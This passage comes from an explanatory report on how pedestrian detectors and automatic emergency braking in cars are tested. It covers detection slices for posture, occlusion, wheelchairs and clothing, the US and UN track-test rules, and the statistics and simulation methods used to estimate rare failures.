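Posture had a smaller effect. The detectors missed people with straight legs close together 7 points more often than people with their legs apart or bent. They missed people seen from the side 3 points more often than people facing the camera and 6 points more often than people facing away. The side view matters because a car usually sees people from the side when they cross in front of it. Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated the tests on people more than 110 pixels tall. All the differences stayed in the same direction and changed by less than 1.5 points on average, so small size does not explain the effects of posture.

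A camera cannot detect a person who is completely hidden behind a vehicle. *CarlaNCAP* (2025) simulates a scenario from Euro NCAP, a European car-safety rating programme, in which a child steps out from behind parked cars. The test car could detect the child only 14% of the time, yet it avoided 66% of the collisions. Two of the simulated roadside sensors, which had a better view, each prevented every collision.

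An occlusion slice therefore needs a rule for the first frame in which a person counts towards recall. If the slice includes frames in which the child is fully hidden, recall can be low even when the detector works well. Starting too late leaves out frames in which a head or an arm is already visible and early braking could help.

### Wheelchairs, clothing and people on the ground

*Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) labelled more than 90,000 people in widely used driving datasets and found that children, wheelchair users and users of personal mobility vehicles were extremely underrepresented.

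For *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) collected more than 28,000 images of people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes, divided them into nine categories, and trained seven detectors on the images. Under the stricter method that averages over several IoU thresholds, average precision ranged from 27.8 for DINO to 49.5 for YOLOX. These scores do not show how many people the detectors missed, because mistaking one category for another also lowers the score.

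The dataset is also very different from real driving conditions. The camera stood on a four-metre pole in a university car park, and the people in the images were graduate students, not regular users of mobility aids. Liu and colleagues trained every detector on wheelchair images, so their results cannot show how well an ordinary driving detector detects wheelchairs when its training data included few of them.

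Tests can also leave out people lying down, as the EuroCity Persons rules do. But the Cruise crash in San Francisco showed that a robotaxi can fail to recognise someone on the ground.

In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested how clothing affects braking in complete cars. They drove three 2023 car models at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing in the dark, dressed in black, in white, in a reflective jacket, or in black with reflective strips on its limbs and joints. Such strips help human drivers recognise a person by the way the body moves. The table gives the average speed reduction with low beams and the recommended crosswalk lighting, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025).

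| Clothing | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 39% | 84% | 100% |
| White | 62% | 32% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket | 0% | 62% | 100% |
| Reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The Honda and the Mazda did not slow for the dummy at any lighting level when it wore the reflective strips. The Subaru hit the dummy only once in 53 runs, when the dummy wore the strips under weaker lighting. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may have made the dummy look like separate pieces instead of a whole person, and that the detection algorithms may be "too brittle". The tests recorded only braking, so they cannot show whether the software failed to detect the dummy or detected it and did not respond. The sample was also small, with at most three runs for each combination of car, clothing, lighting and crossing direction.

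Road workers usually wear reflective strips on bright fluorescent fabric, not on black. The American motoring organisation AAA tested that clothing on four other models in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). The clothing did no harm in daylight, when the cars avoided the dummy 95% of the time, according to AAA's (2025) fact sheet. At night, its effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, depending on the car. A slice for high-visibility clothing therefore has to include darkness.

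Costumes are harder to cover than safety jackets, because a developer can buy every approved type of jacket but there is no complete list of what people wear at Halloween.

### Choosing test images by risk

When difficult cases are rare, a random sample of images contains few of them. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) proposes choosing images by risk instead. Hüger, who works for the automotive software company CARIAD, asked a language model to list conditions that could make pedestrians hard to detect. He kept six that simple signals could identify: darkness, people close to vehicles (as a stand-in for occlusion), small pedestrians, motion blur, glare and crowds. Each has a weight, from 0.05 for blur to 0.23 for occlusion, and an image's risk score is the sum of the weights that apply to it. The weights reflect Hüger's judgement of how severe, common and hard to detect each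 hazard is, and how likely good average results are to create false confidence.

Hüger then took 1,000 frames from the Zenseact Open Dataset and selected 200 at random, 200 by simple rules and the 200 with the highest risk scores. He ran the same detector, YOLOv8n, the smallest version of YOLOv8, on all three sets without retraining it.

| | Random | Simple rules | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
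| Recall | 4.5% | 5.3% | 12.7% |
| Miss rate | 95.5% | 94.7% | 87.3% |
| Frames in a risk slice with a missed pedestrian | 34.0% | 35.0% | 98.5% |

Recall nearly tripled on the risk-selected frames, which were supposed to be harder. Hüger warns that this does not show the detector is more robust in risky conditions. The risk-selected frames contained more pedestrians, and the detector had found at least one person in more of those frames.

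The second difference is that the method can leave out the detector's worst failures when it picks frames, because it uses the detector's own output to identify small pedestrians, crowds and people near vehicles. If the detector finds nobody in a frame full of people, none of those three slices applies, and the frame may get a risk score of zero. The selection therefore favours frames in which the detector has found at least some of the people.

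The rise from 34.0% to 98.5% in the bottom row is also easy to misread, because a frame counts there only if it belongs to a risk slice, and only 366 of the 1,000 frames did. A random set of 200 would contain about 73 such frames, and 68 frames in Hüger's random set counted. Within the risk slices, a randomly chosen frame was therefore almost as likely to contain a missed pedestrian as one with a top risk score. The method filled the test with frames from the chosen slices, but this measure is little evidence that it found the harder frames within them.

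The detector's weakness limits what the experiment can show. It misses 19 people in 20 on ordinary frames, so almost every crowded street contains a miss and the slices are hard to tell apart. Among the risk-selected frames, recall was 13.5% for the small-pedestrian slice and 12.4% for the blur slice. A detector good enough for a car would miss far fewer people, perhaps in different conditions, and finding its failures would test the method harder.

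Selection also cannot supply images that the pool lacks. The pool of 1,000 frames had two night scenes and three with glare. The risk-selected set included both night scenes but none of the glare scenes. Hüger recommends publishing the measured result along with a list of the slices that have too little data. Readers would then know that these figures provide almost no evidence about darkness, even though it had the second-highest weight.

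### Hazards nobody listed

Slice testing covers only the properties someone thought to label. A team that never considers reflective strips won't create a slice for them, so its detector could pass every test and still fail to recognise a road worker wearing them. Asking a language model for ideas, as Hüger did, can reduce oversights, but it mostly returns hazards that people have already written about. Some ideas also can't be made into usable slices. One was to test interactions at crosswalks, which Hüger had to drop because no simple signal could identify them reliably.

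Automatic slice discovery uses a detector's errors to find groups of images it handles badly. In a common form, a network converts each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images have similar lists, and an algorithm looks for clusters with unusually many misses. A person then examines each cluster to find what its images have in common. If most of them show people carrying umbrellas, the developer can create an umbrella slice and collect new images to check the weakness.

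The clusters do not always have a clear meaning. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) compares its own method with an earlier one, DOMINO, on several image collections. In a test on photographs of celebrities, it was hard to tell what the images in DOMINO's slices had in common, and one slice flagged as weak had a slightly lower error rate than the data as a whole. The newer method's slices are easier to understand because it searches along properties that people have defined in advance. People still have to choose those properties, but the method can find bad combinations of them that nobody suspected.

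Finding a weakness also requires labelled examples of it. If no image in the test set shows a person lying in the road, no algorithm can use that set to discover that the detector misses such people. Developers with cars on the road can search their recordings for more examples. They might look for people whom the detector first reported at very short range, or places where lidar registered an object and the camera software did not. Annotators can then label those recordings and add them to the tests.

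Recall on such a collection does not estimate recall in normal driving, because the search selects for failures. The developer has to keep a random sample to estimate that. The search also finds only errors that left some sign in the recordings. It would not find a pedestrian whom every sensor missed in every frame and whom the car passed without contact.

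## Track tests and the pass marks set by regulators

Recorded images can show whether a detector finds a person, but not whether the car stops in time. In a track test, a complete car drives towards a dummy, and the tester records whether the car hits it and, if so, at what speed. The result depends on the whole car, from the sensors to the tyres, so the pass mark does not specify a recall figure for the detector.

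### How a track test works

A moving platform carries an adult or child dummy with swinging legs across the road or along it. The tester chooses the car's speed, the lighting, the dummy's direction and whether parked cars hide the dummy at first. In the US version, the driver holds a steady speed from four seconds before the expected impact. When the car warns or brakes, the driver lifts off the accelerator but does not touch the brake.

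A car can pass a track test even if its detector misses the dummy in many frames. At 60 km/h, a car four seconds from impact is 67 metres away. With the half-second delay and braking rate used earlier for stopping distances, it needs about 28 metres to stop. At ten frames per second, the detector could miss a dummy in plain view for the first 23 frames without causing a collision. A car with a perfect detector still fails if its software responds too slowly or its brakes are too weak.

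Impact speed is more informative than a pass or fail result. A car that hits the dummy at 5 km/h and one that hits it at 50 km/h both fail a test that forbids contact, but the second would be far more likely to kill a real pedestrian.

### The US standard

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127 covers cars and light trucks up to 4,536 kilograms. The pedestrian tests below come from *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* in eCFR, the government's online code. Overlap is how far across the car's front the dummy would be at impact if the car did not brake, so 50% is the middle.

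| Scenario | Dummy and its speed | Car speed | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing from the right, 25% overlap | Adult, 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day |
| Crossing from the right, 50% overlap | Adult, 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day, low beams, high beams |
| Crossing from the left, 50% overlap | Adult, 8 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day |
| Crossing from behind parked cars, 50% overlap | Child, 5 km/h | 10–50 km/h | Day |
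| Standing with its back to the car, 25% overlap | Adult, still | 10–55 km/h | Day, low beams, high beams |
| Walking away along the lane, 25% overlap | Adult, 5 km/h | 10–65 km/h | Day, low beams, high beams |

The car must warn the driver and must not touch the dummy. The standard allows no failed runs, and the tester may pick any speed in the range. Braking for pedestrians must also work at speeds up to 73 km/h, although no pedestrian test is run above 65 km/h.

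Only one of the 12 combinations of scenario and lighting uses the child dummy, and none tests a child in the dark. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the notice that introduced the standard, reports that 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. The night tests allow at most 0.2 lux of light apart from the car's own headlights, and the day tests need at least 2,000 lux. These limits exclude dusk and most lit streets at night. The tests also leave out rain, fog and driving into low sun.

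The child test is demanding, however. The parked cars stand at least 2.2 metres from the path of the test car's centre. At 5 km/h the dummy covers that distance in about 1.6 seconds, so at the minimum spacing it comes into view roughly that long before impact. A car at 50 km/h is then 22 metres away and, on the earlier assumptions, needs 20.7 metres to stop. The detector can therefore miss the dummy for about a tenth of a second, or one frame, and the car can still stop in time. If the car brakes at 9 metres per second squared, which a dry track with good grip allows, the detector can miss about three frames.

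Two further tests check for false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover roadworks, and in the other it passes between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart. Automatic braking must not add 0.25 g or more to the peak deceleration that the driver's braking alone would produce. Both tests take place in daylight at 80 km/h, a speed at which the standard does not require pedestrian braking. A car could pass them with its pedestrian braking inactive, so they barely check whether the system brakes for people who are not there. A developer could lower the confidence threshold to pass the dummy tests, and these two tests might not detect the extra false alarms.

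### A standard that no car has to meet yet

Carmakers must comply by 1 September 2029, with another year for small manufacturers. They petitioned for changes in June 2024, but the agency left the standard largely intact that November. In January 2025 their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, challenged the standard in a federal appeals court. The court put the case on hold the next month while the government reviewed the standard, and the case was still on hold in April 2026, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026).

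On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to September 2031. The agency said it proposed the delay because the technology has progressed less than it expected. In preliminary tests, 2025 vehicle models had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register, and the 2029 deadline stands unless the agency adopts the change.

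The Alliance's president had called the standard "disastrous", predicting that it would frustrate drivers and raise prices without really improving safety. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, calls the delay unnecessary. In *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, Perez (2026) quotes the group's complaint that the same government department is speeding up the deployment of automated vehicles, which also rely on automatic braking.

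Teledyne FLIR's *FMVSS No. 127 Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Test Report* describes tests that the agency ran in 2023. One of five vehicles passed every scenario, and the other four each failed at least two. Teledyne FLIR sells thermal cameras, so it benefits if existing sensors look inadequate. Even so, its report shows that a vehicle on sale in 2023 could already pass. That vehicle was also the smallest and lightest of the five, so the others may have failed partly because they took longer to stop, not because they detected the dummy later.

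### UN rules and consumer ratings

UN Regulation 152, which applies in the European Union, Japan and elsewhere, is more lenient. It defines emergency braking as a system for "avoiding or mitigating" a collision. At lower test speeds the car must avoid the dummy, but at higher speeds it may hit the dummy at a reduced speed. Testers run each set-up twice, with a third run if one fails. Up to 10% of the pedestrian runs may fail.

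That allowance makes a large difference. Suppose a test programme has 60 runs and a car fails one run in ten. It would pass all 60 about once in 550 attempts, but it would stay within a 10% allowance about 60% of the time. A much better car, which fails one run in 100, would still have a 45% chance of at least one failure in 60 runs. Carmakers therefore have some reason to worry about a rule that permits no failures. A 10% allowance is easier to defend for a system that backs up a human driver than for one that replaces the driver.

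Euro NCAP's protocol sets a consumer rating, not a legal minimum, so a car that does badly can still go on sale. Cars earn points for avoiding the dummy or slowing down before they hit it, in scenarios that include a child stepping out from behind parked cars. NHTSA (2025) postponed adding pedestrian braking to the US rating programme by one model year, from 2026 to 2027.

The UN regulation on automated driving systems instead holds the whole vehicle's driving to the standard of a competent human driver. This standard does not translate directly into a recall percentage for pedestrians, so a developer would still have to derive one from the hazards and the operational design domain (ODD).

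In the United States, FMVSS 127 applies to light vehicles with or without a driver. Zoox, a robotaxi developer, asked for an exemption, arguing that a braking test designed around human drivers does not account for the other ways an automated vehicle can avoid a collision, and might limit them. NHTSA refused, saying it expects such vehicles to be able to identify an imminent crash and brake. Zoox's objection to what the test measures is reasonable, because a robotaxi that slows down before it reaches the parked cars avoids the emergency. But a robotaxi will sometimes meet a child it had no reason to expect, and then it needs to brake at least as well as an ordinary car. US regulators also plan to ask the public how they should assess automated driving, with the aim of developing repeatable tests of particular driving skills.

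### What cars have done on the track

The tests Hsu analysed show how much results can vary between cars and scenarios. In 2020, testers under NHTSA's supervision drove 11 cars of that model year towards an adult dummy at 40 km/h. The dummy crossed from either side, stood still or walked away along the lane. The testers recorded whether the collision warning went off, which Hsu takes as a sign that the car had detected the dummy. These are the totals for all 11 cars.

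| Light | Runs | Runs with no warning |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 190 | 16 (8%) |
| Night, high beams | 191 | 32 (17%) |
| Night, low beams | 152 | 50 (33%) |

The share of runs without a warning was twice as high with high beams as in daylight, though Hsu describes the results as similar. Two of the cars warned the driver in every run, with more than 50 runs each. Two others together warned in 36 of 37 daylight runs but in none of 22 runs with low beams.

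The dummy's movement mattered as much as light for some cars. One car gave no warning in 19 runs with a crossing dummy but warned in 15 of 19 runs when the dummy was standing or walking away. Another warned in all 28 crossing runs but in only 7 of the other 19. If a developer or regulator had tested only one kind of movement, that choice would have decided which of these two cars passed.

A warning can also come too late to help. With low beams, one car warned in three of six crossing runs, but on average only 0.18 seconds before impact when the dummy came from the near side and 0.06 seconds when it came from the far side. At 40 km/h, a car travels two metres in 0.18 seconds. Counting warnings overstates how well this car performed, and measuring impact speed would have revealed the problem. Counting warnings can also understate a car's performance, since a car may brake without a warning.

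In an older set of tests, AAA's *Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (2019), cars avoided child dummies less often than adult ones. At 20 mph, the four cars avoided a crossing adult dummy in 40% of their combined runs and slowed before impact in another 35%. With a child dummy, they avoided a collision in 11% of runs and slowed in another 25%. The child dummy ran out from between parked cars, so the gap reflects how late it came into view as well as its size. At 30 mph, three of the four cars slowed by less than 5 mph in their first run with the adult dummy.

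Cars have improved since then, at least in good light. The four models in AAA's 2025 clothing tests avoided the dummy in 95% of daylight runs. Those tests do not show whether detection of children has improved as much. Night-time results still differ widely between cars, as Kidd and Spivey's clothing tests for IIHS showed.

### What five passes out of five can prove

Suppose a car avoids the dummy in all five runs of a scenario. If its true chance of success in each run is p, and the runs are independent, the chance of five successes is p⁵. The lowest value of p that is still reasonably consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce five successes only 5% of the time:

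p⁵ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55

Five passes out of five therefore show only that the car succeeds at least 55% of the time. A car that fails one run in five would still pass all five about a third of the time. The illustrative risk budget for a driverless car allowed one miss in 15,000 encounters, and no affordable number of track runs comes close to confirming that a car meets it.

The calculation may understate the car's success rate in the tested scenario. Five runs with the same dummy, in the same light and on the same track, are nearly the same event repeated, so a car that succeeds once will probably succeed again. This similarity also means the runs provide little evidence about how the car would respond to someone who looks or moves differently. One of the cars in Hsu's data warned in all 18 daylight runs, which by the same formula puts its success rate at 85% or more, but it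 warned in none of the 11 runs with low beams.

More runs of the same scenario would not have revealed that weakness. A tester with a fixed budget can often learn more by changing the pedestrian's clothing, the light or the direction than by repeating a run the car has already passed, although a few repeats are still needed to catch erratic behaviour.

### Tuning to the test

Developers know the test scenarios in advance, and federal rules specify the size, appearance and radar reflection of the dummies. A developer can train a detector on images of the dummy, or adjust the braking software for a dummy moving at exactly 5 km/h, without making the car better at finding real people. This can also happen unintentionally. If engineers keep whichever software version does best on the official test, they will gradually favour versions that suit the dummy.

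The evidence that carmakers build systems only to pass the tests is mixed. About 90% of new light vehicles built in 2022 had AEB under a voluntary agreement, but the agreement covered only low-speed braking, and most deaths and injuries happen above 40 km/h. NHTSA concluded that ratings and voluntary promises could not guarantee good performance where it mattered most. However, many 2019 and 2020 models repeatedly avoided the pedestrian dummy at speeds above those in the agency's test procedures at the time, so their developers had not built them only to pass.

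A range of test speeds makes it harder to tune a car narrowly to the test, because the car has to work at 37 km/h as well as at 40. FMVSS 127 sets a range for the car's speed but not for the dummy's speed or posture. The reflective strips in the IIHS tests show why variation in appearance matters too. Owners' manuals for the cars in Hsu's data list other cases the tests leave out, such as umbrellas, luggage, wheelchairs and people who are not upright. One manual excludes anyone under a metre tall, which would rule out most three-year-olds.

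### Fewer crashes on real roads

Carmakers can answer that systems developed around fixed tests have still prevented crashes. IIHS estimated in 2022 that pedestrian AEB reduces pedestrian crashes by 25% to 27%, and NHTSA cites this figure to support its standard. For front-to-rear crashes between vehicles, the estimate is 50%. The pedestrian figure comes from crashes involving real people in ordinary clothes, so the systems must recognise more than test dummies.

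The pedestrian figure is an average, and IIHS found no clear reduction at night on roads without street lighting. This fits the track results with low beams, and the benefit was therefore weakest in conditions where many pedestrians die. The study compared cars with and without the system, not cars developed with and without a test to pass, so it does not show that the tests caused the improvement. NHTSA expects FMVSS 127 to save at least 362 lives a year, including people in vehicles, but that forecast is for cars that meet a much stricter standard.

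A reduction in crashes cannot be converted into recall either. If a group of drivers would hit 100 pedestrians without AEB, a 26% reduction means they hit 74 with it. The detector would have missed some of those 74 and found others too late, and others would have stepped out too close for any car to stop. The figure also excludes the far larger number of people for whom the driver braked in time, and whom a driverless car would have to detect by itself.

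## How much testing a rare event needs, and what simulation adds

Five track runs without a collision are far too few to confirm the illustrative target for a driverless car, which allows one miss in 15,000 encounters. Those five runs are consistent with a failure rate as high as 45%.

### The rule of three

The reasoning behind the 45% figure extends to any number of independent encounters. If a detector misses a person with probability p in each one, its chance of getting through n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the miss rate:

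(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works well for more than about 30 trials, but for the five track runs it would give 60% instead of the exact 45%.

To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses no more than one person in 15,000, a developer needs about 3 × 15,000 = 45,000 encounters without a miss. At the assumed rate of one critical encounter every 10,000 miles, that is 450 million miles.

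This figure assumes that someone notices every miss. In the illustrative risk budget, half of all misses end without a collision because the person stops or gets out of the way, and a car that never detected the person may have no record of the miss. A developer who sees only the collisions has to confirm a collision rate of one in 300 million miles, which takes 900 million collision-free miles.

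A record with no misses is also weaker evidence for small groups. If 5% of encounters involve children, 45,000 encounters include 2,250 with children, enough to show only that the detector misses at most 1 child in 750. Confirming a miss rate of at most 1 in 15,000 for children alone would take 9 billion miles.

A detector that meets the target can still fail this test. One that misses 1 person in 30,000, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 45,000 encounters without a miss. A detector ten times better than the target has a 74% chance. The developer therefore needs a detector much better than the target to have a good chance of proving that it complies.

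### Misses and software updates

If the detector misses someone during the test, the developer can still confirm the target, but needs more encounters. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, give a general formula for records that contain failures. For one miss, the upper bound is the rate at which a test would produce one miss or none only 5% of the time. If m is the expected number of misses, this means:

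e⁻ᵐ × (1 + m) = 0.05

The solution is m ≈ 4.74, compared with 3 for a clean record. The same method gives the rest of this table for the 1-in-15,000 target.

| Misses during the test | Encounters needed | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45,000 | 450 million |
| 1 | 71,000 | 710 million |
| 2 | 94,000 | 940 million |
| 5 | 158,000 | 1.6 billion |

The developer has to choose a row before the test starts. If it plans for 45,000 encounters, sees one miss and then decides to continue to 71,000, a detector exactly at the limit gets a second chance to pass, which raises its overall probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

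In practice, a developer will want to fix the detector after a miss, but the fix weakens the statistical evidence more than the miss did. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian after 30,000 encounters, the developer retrains the network, and the new version completes 15,000 encounters without a miss. Two-thirds of the 45,000 encounters then belong to the old version, and retraining can change recall even for pedestrians unrelated to the fix. The new version's own record supports only an upper limit of 1 miss in 5,000 encounters. If none of the old version's record can be counted, the developer needs another 30,000 encounters without a miss.

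Running the new detector on recordings of the old encounters recovers some of this evidence. But the recordings the developer used for retraining no longer count as a test.

Waymo bases most of its safety research on all its driverless miles, pooled across many software releases, because splitting the miles by release would reduce statistical power. Pooling is a sensible way to measure the fleet's overall effect on safety, but it cannot show that the latest release is as good as the average of earlier ones. Waymo assesses each release separately before deployment.

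### What fleet mileage can show

Kalra and Paddock made the same kind of calculation for traffic deaths and injuries. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles driven. The table gives the miles an automated fleet would need to drive to support three kinds of conclusion at 95% confidence.

| Conclusion | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for injuries |
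|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, after a record with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate lies within 20% of the estimate | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is below the human rate, when it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

The mileage in the bottom row would give the fleet an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement. If the fleet were only 5% safer than human drivers, demonstrating that would take 215 billion miles. Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to reach 275 million miles, and concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before release.

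One fleet, Waymo's, has now driven that far, although mostly after release. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, and its total passed 300 million by late October (Fraga, 2026, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*). But the 275 million figure applies only to a record with no deaths, and the human death rate behind it includes motorways, which Waymo leaves out of its own comparisons. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough to test deaths separately.

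Testing for pedestrian deaths alone would take longer still. US drivers covered about 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, and 7,522 pedestrians died that year, or one per 425 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive almost 1.3 billion miles without a pedestrian death to show that its rate was no higher.

The fleet is closer to the 450 million miles in the detector example. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles through March, so the fleet added about 50 million in the next three months. At that pace it would reach 450 million around the middle of 2027. However, if Waymo used one software version for three months, it would have only about 5,000 critical encounters at the assumed rate. Even with no misses, those encounters would support an upper limit on the miss rate of about 1 in 1,700, which is nine times the allowed rate.

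Smaller fleets have much less evidence. Tesla's robotaxis passed 10 million miles in December 2026, but Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether this included supervised driving. On the same assumptions, 10 million miles contain 1,000 critical encounters and can support a limit of about 1 in 330.

### Why fixing each failure may not be enough

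Developers also drive to find failures and fix them. Philip Koopman, a vehicle-safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that this cycle can stop producing much improvement long before the car is safe. Koopman (2018) compares two imaginary cars, each of which meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and is tested for a billion miles.

The first car has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. During the test, engineers see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. The second car has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. It also meets about 1,000 surprises during the test, but nearly all are of different kinds, so engineers see only 1% of the kinds. If they fix every kind they see, the average distance between surprises grows from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

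Real driving probably mixes the two. Suppose half the surprises come from 50 fairly common kinds and half from 50,000 very rare ones. After a billion miles of testing and fixing, the distance between surprises doubles to about 2.02 million miles. After a second billion, it rises only to 2.04 million. A developer who extrapolated from the first billion miles would greatly overestimate the progress from the second. Koopman's blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) calls this limit a ceiling and the many rare kinds the "heavy tail" of the distribution.

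A developer can get some idea of which of Koopman's two cars its own resembles by counting the kinds of failure that have occurred exactly once. That count divided by the total number of failures is roughly the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. It would be about 99% for the second car and almost zero for the first.

The count depends on what makes two failures the same kind. Ed Olson, who runs the automated-vehicle developer May Mobility, gives the example of someone walking down the street with a disco ball (Tech Brew, 2026). If training on that image also teaches the detector to find people carrying mirrors and balloons, there are fewer kinds of failure than a list of strange objects suggests. If it only teaches the detector about disco balls, the developer has fixed one of 100,000 kinds. Koopman accepts that engineers can use road data to anticipate whole classes of unusual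 situations, but doubts that this will cover everything.

Waymo, by contrast, argues that its crash rates would be much higher if its software could not handle difficult situations. Its cars drive millions of miles a week, so they regularly encounter pedestrians appearing from behind parked vehicles. This is a good argument about situations that are rare for one driver but common for a fleet. It does not apply to Koopman's second car, because a fleet with 300 million miles would have encountered only 0.3% of that car's surprises.

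### Importance sampling

A simulator can repeat a dangerous encounter thousands of times without endangering anyone. But if it samples encounters at the rate they occur on the road, it wastes most of its runs. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* gives the example of one car following another. Almost every combination of speed and distance is safe, so random tests may produce too few failures to estimate their probability.

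Importance sampling deliberately simulates more of the dangerous cases and corrects for this afterwards. Each run gets a weight:

weight = how often the case occurs on the road ÷ how often it occurs in the test

Suppose a pedestrian steps out very late from behind a van in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, and the car hits 1 in 10 of these pedestrians and no one else. The true collision rate is then 1 in 10,000 encounters. The developer runs 10,000 simulations and uses importance sampling to make half of them late encounters. Each late run therefore has a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002.

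| | Ordinary sampling | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Late encounters in 10,000 runs | 10 | 5,000 |
| Expected collisions | 1 | 500 |
| Weight of each collision | 1 | 0.002 |
| Expected weighted total | 1 | 1 |
| Estimated rate, on average | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Standard error, as a share of the rate | 100% | 4.4% |

Ordinary sampling and importance sampling agree on average, but ordinary sampling often produces either no collisions or two or three. It would need more than 5 million runs to be as precise as importance sampling.

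The method works this well only if the developer knows which encounters are dangerous. Suppose low sun also makes the car hit 1 person in 5,000 in the supposedly safe encounters, which triples the true collision rate. The 5,000 ordinary runs would contain one such collision on average, but there is a 37% chance that they would contain none. In that case, the developer would report a third of the real risk, with a misleadingly small margin of error. If one did appear, that single run, with its weight of almost 2, would triple the estimate.

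The weights also come from outside the simulator. If pedestrians actually step out late in 1 encounter in 200, the estimate is one-fifth of the true value, and running more simulations will not reveal the error.

Some methods use earlier simulation runs to find more dangerous ones. The simulator can keep the tenth of runs in which the car came closest to hitting someone, create variations on those runs, and again keep the closest tenth. After four rounds, it has reached events with a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues developed a more sophisticated method of this sort in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* to estimate the probability of dangerous events in simulation. Working in rounds can miss some collisions because the search follows near misses. If the detector can't see a person, the car may drive normally until it hits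 her, with no near misses beforehand to guide the search.

### Adaptive stress testing

In adaptive stress testing, a search algorithm tries to cause a collision by controlling things the car cannot, such as when a pedestrian speeds up or which frames contain a detection error. It scores points for causing a collision and loses points for using unlikely events, so over many attempts it learns to produce the most plausible collision it can find.

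For instance, the algorithm might find two ways to make a car hit a pedestrian. In one, the detector misses her in five frames in a row, with a 5% chance of a miss in each frame. If the misses are independent, the chance of all five is about 3 in 10 million. In the other, she suddenly speeds up, which happens once in 10,000 encounters, and the detector misses her in one frame, for a combined chance of 5 in a million. The algorithm would rank the second higher because it is 16 times as likely, and engineers would know which weakness to fix first.

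The ranking can be wrong if the probabilities behind it are wrong. If misses come in long runs because the pedestrian is wearing dark clothes, five in a row may be far more likely than calculated, and the algorithm will have picked the wrong collision. The total risk also includes all the less likely collisions. If there are 1,000 separate routes to a collision with a chance of 3 in 10 million each, together they are about 60 times as likely as the one the algorithm reported.

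### Extrapolating from near misses

Real near misses are more common than collisions, and engineers can use extreme value theory to estimate from them how often collisions should occur. They use the same mathematics to estimate how often a river will rise above its record level. For a car, they record the shortest time to collision (TTC) in each encounter, look at how quickly the number of encounters falls as the TTC gets shorter, and extend the curve to zero, where the car hits the person.

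A hypothetical fleet has had 45,000 encounters and no collisions. The time to collision (TTC) fell below 1.5 seconds in 1,000 encounters, below 1 second in 100 and below 0.5 seconds in 10. The count drops by a factor of ten with each half-second, so extending this trend to a TTC of zero gives about one expected collision in 45,000 encounters. The rule of three would give only an upper limit of three collisions in the same number of encounters.

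The estimate depends heavily on the few most serious near misses. If 15 encounters had fallen below half a second instead of 10, the curve that statisticians normally use for such data would predict about three collisions. With 5, it would predict 0.07, nearly 50 times lower. A count of 10 can easily vary by 5 in either direction through chance.

The theory also assumes that collisions are more extreme versions of near misses. This is plausible when a car detects everyone but sometimes brakes a little late, but doubtful when the car fails to detect someone, because that collision has a different cause. If the car calculates TTC from its own detections, the people it never detects do not appear in the data.

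### Reconstructing crashes

Past crashes show which situations are dangerous to human drivers. Investigators work out the path and speed of everyone involved, and a developer can then simulate the crash with its own software driving one of the vehicles. Waymo did this with fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the simulated crashes when it replaced the road user who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond.

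The first result depends heavily on which crashes were chosen. If a driver caused a crash by speeding or running a red light, software that obeys the rules will avoid it even if it is bad at detecting people. The 82% is a better test of how the car reacts in an emergency, but it also covers only crashes that humans had. Any such collection omits crashes that a human driver would have avoided easily, such as Uber's in Tempe.

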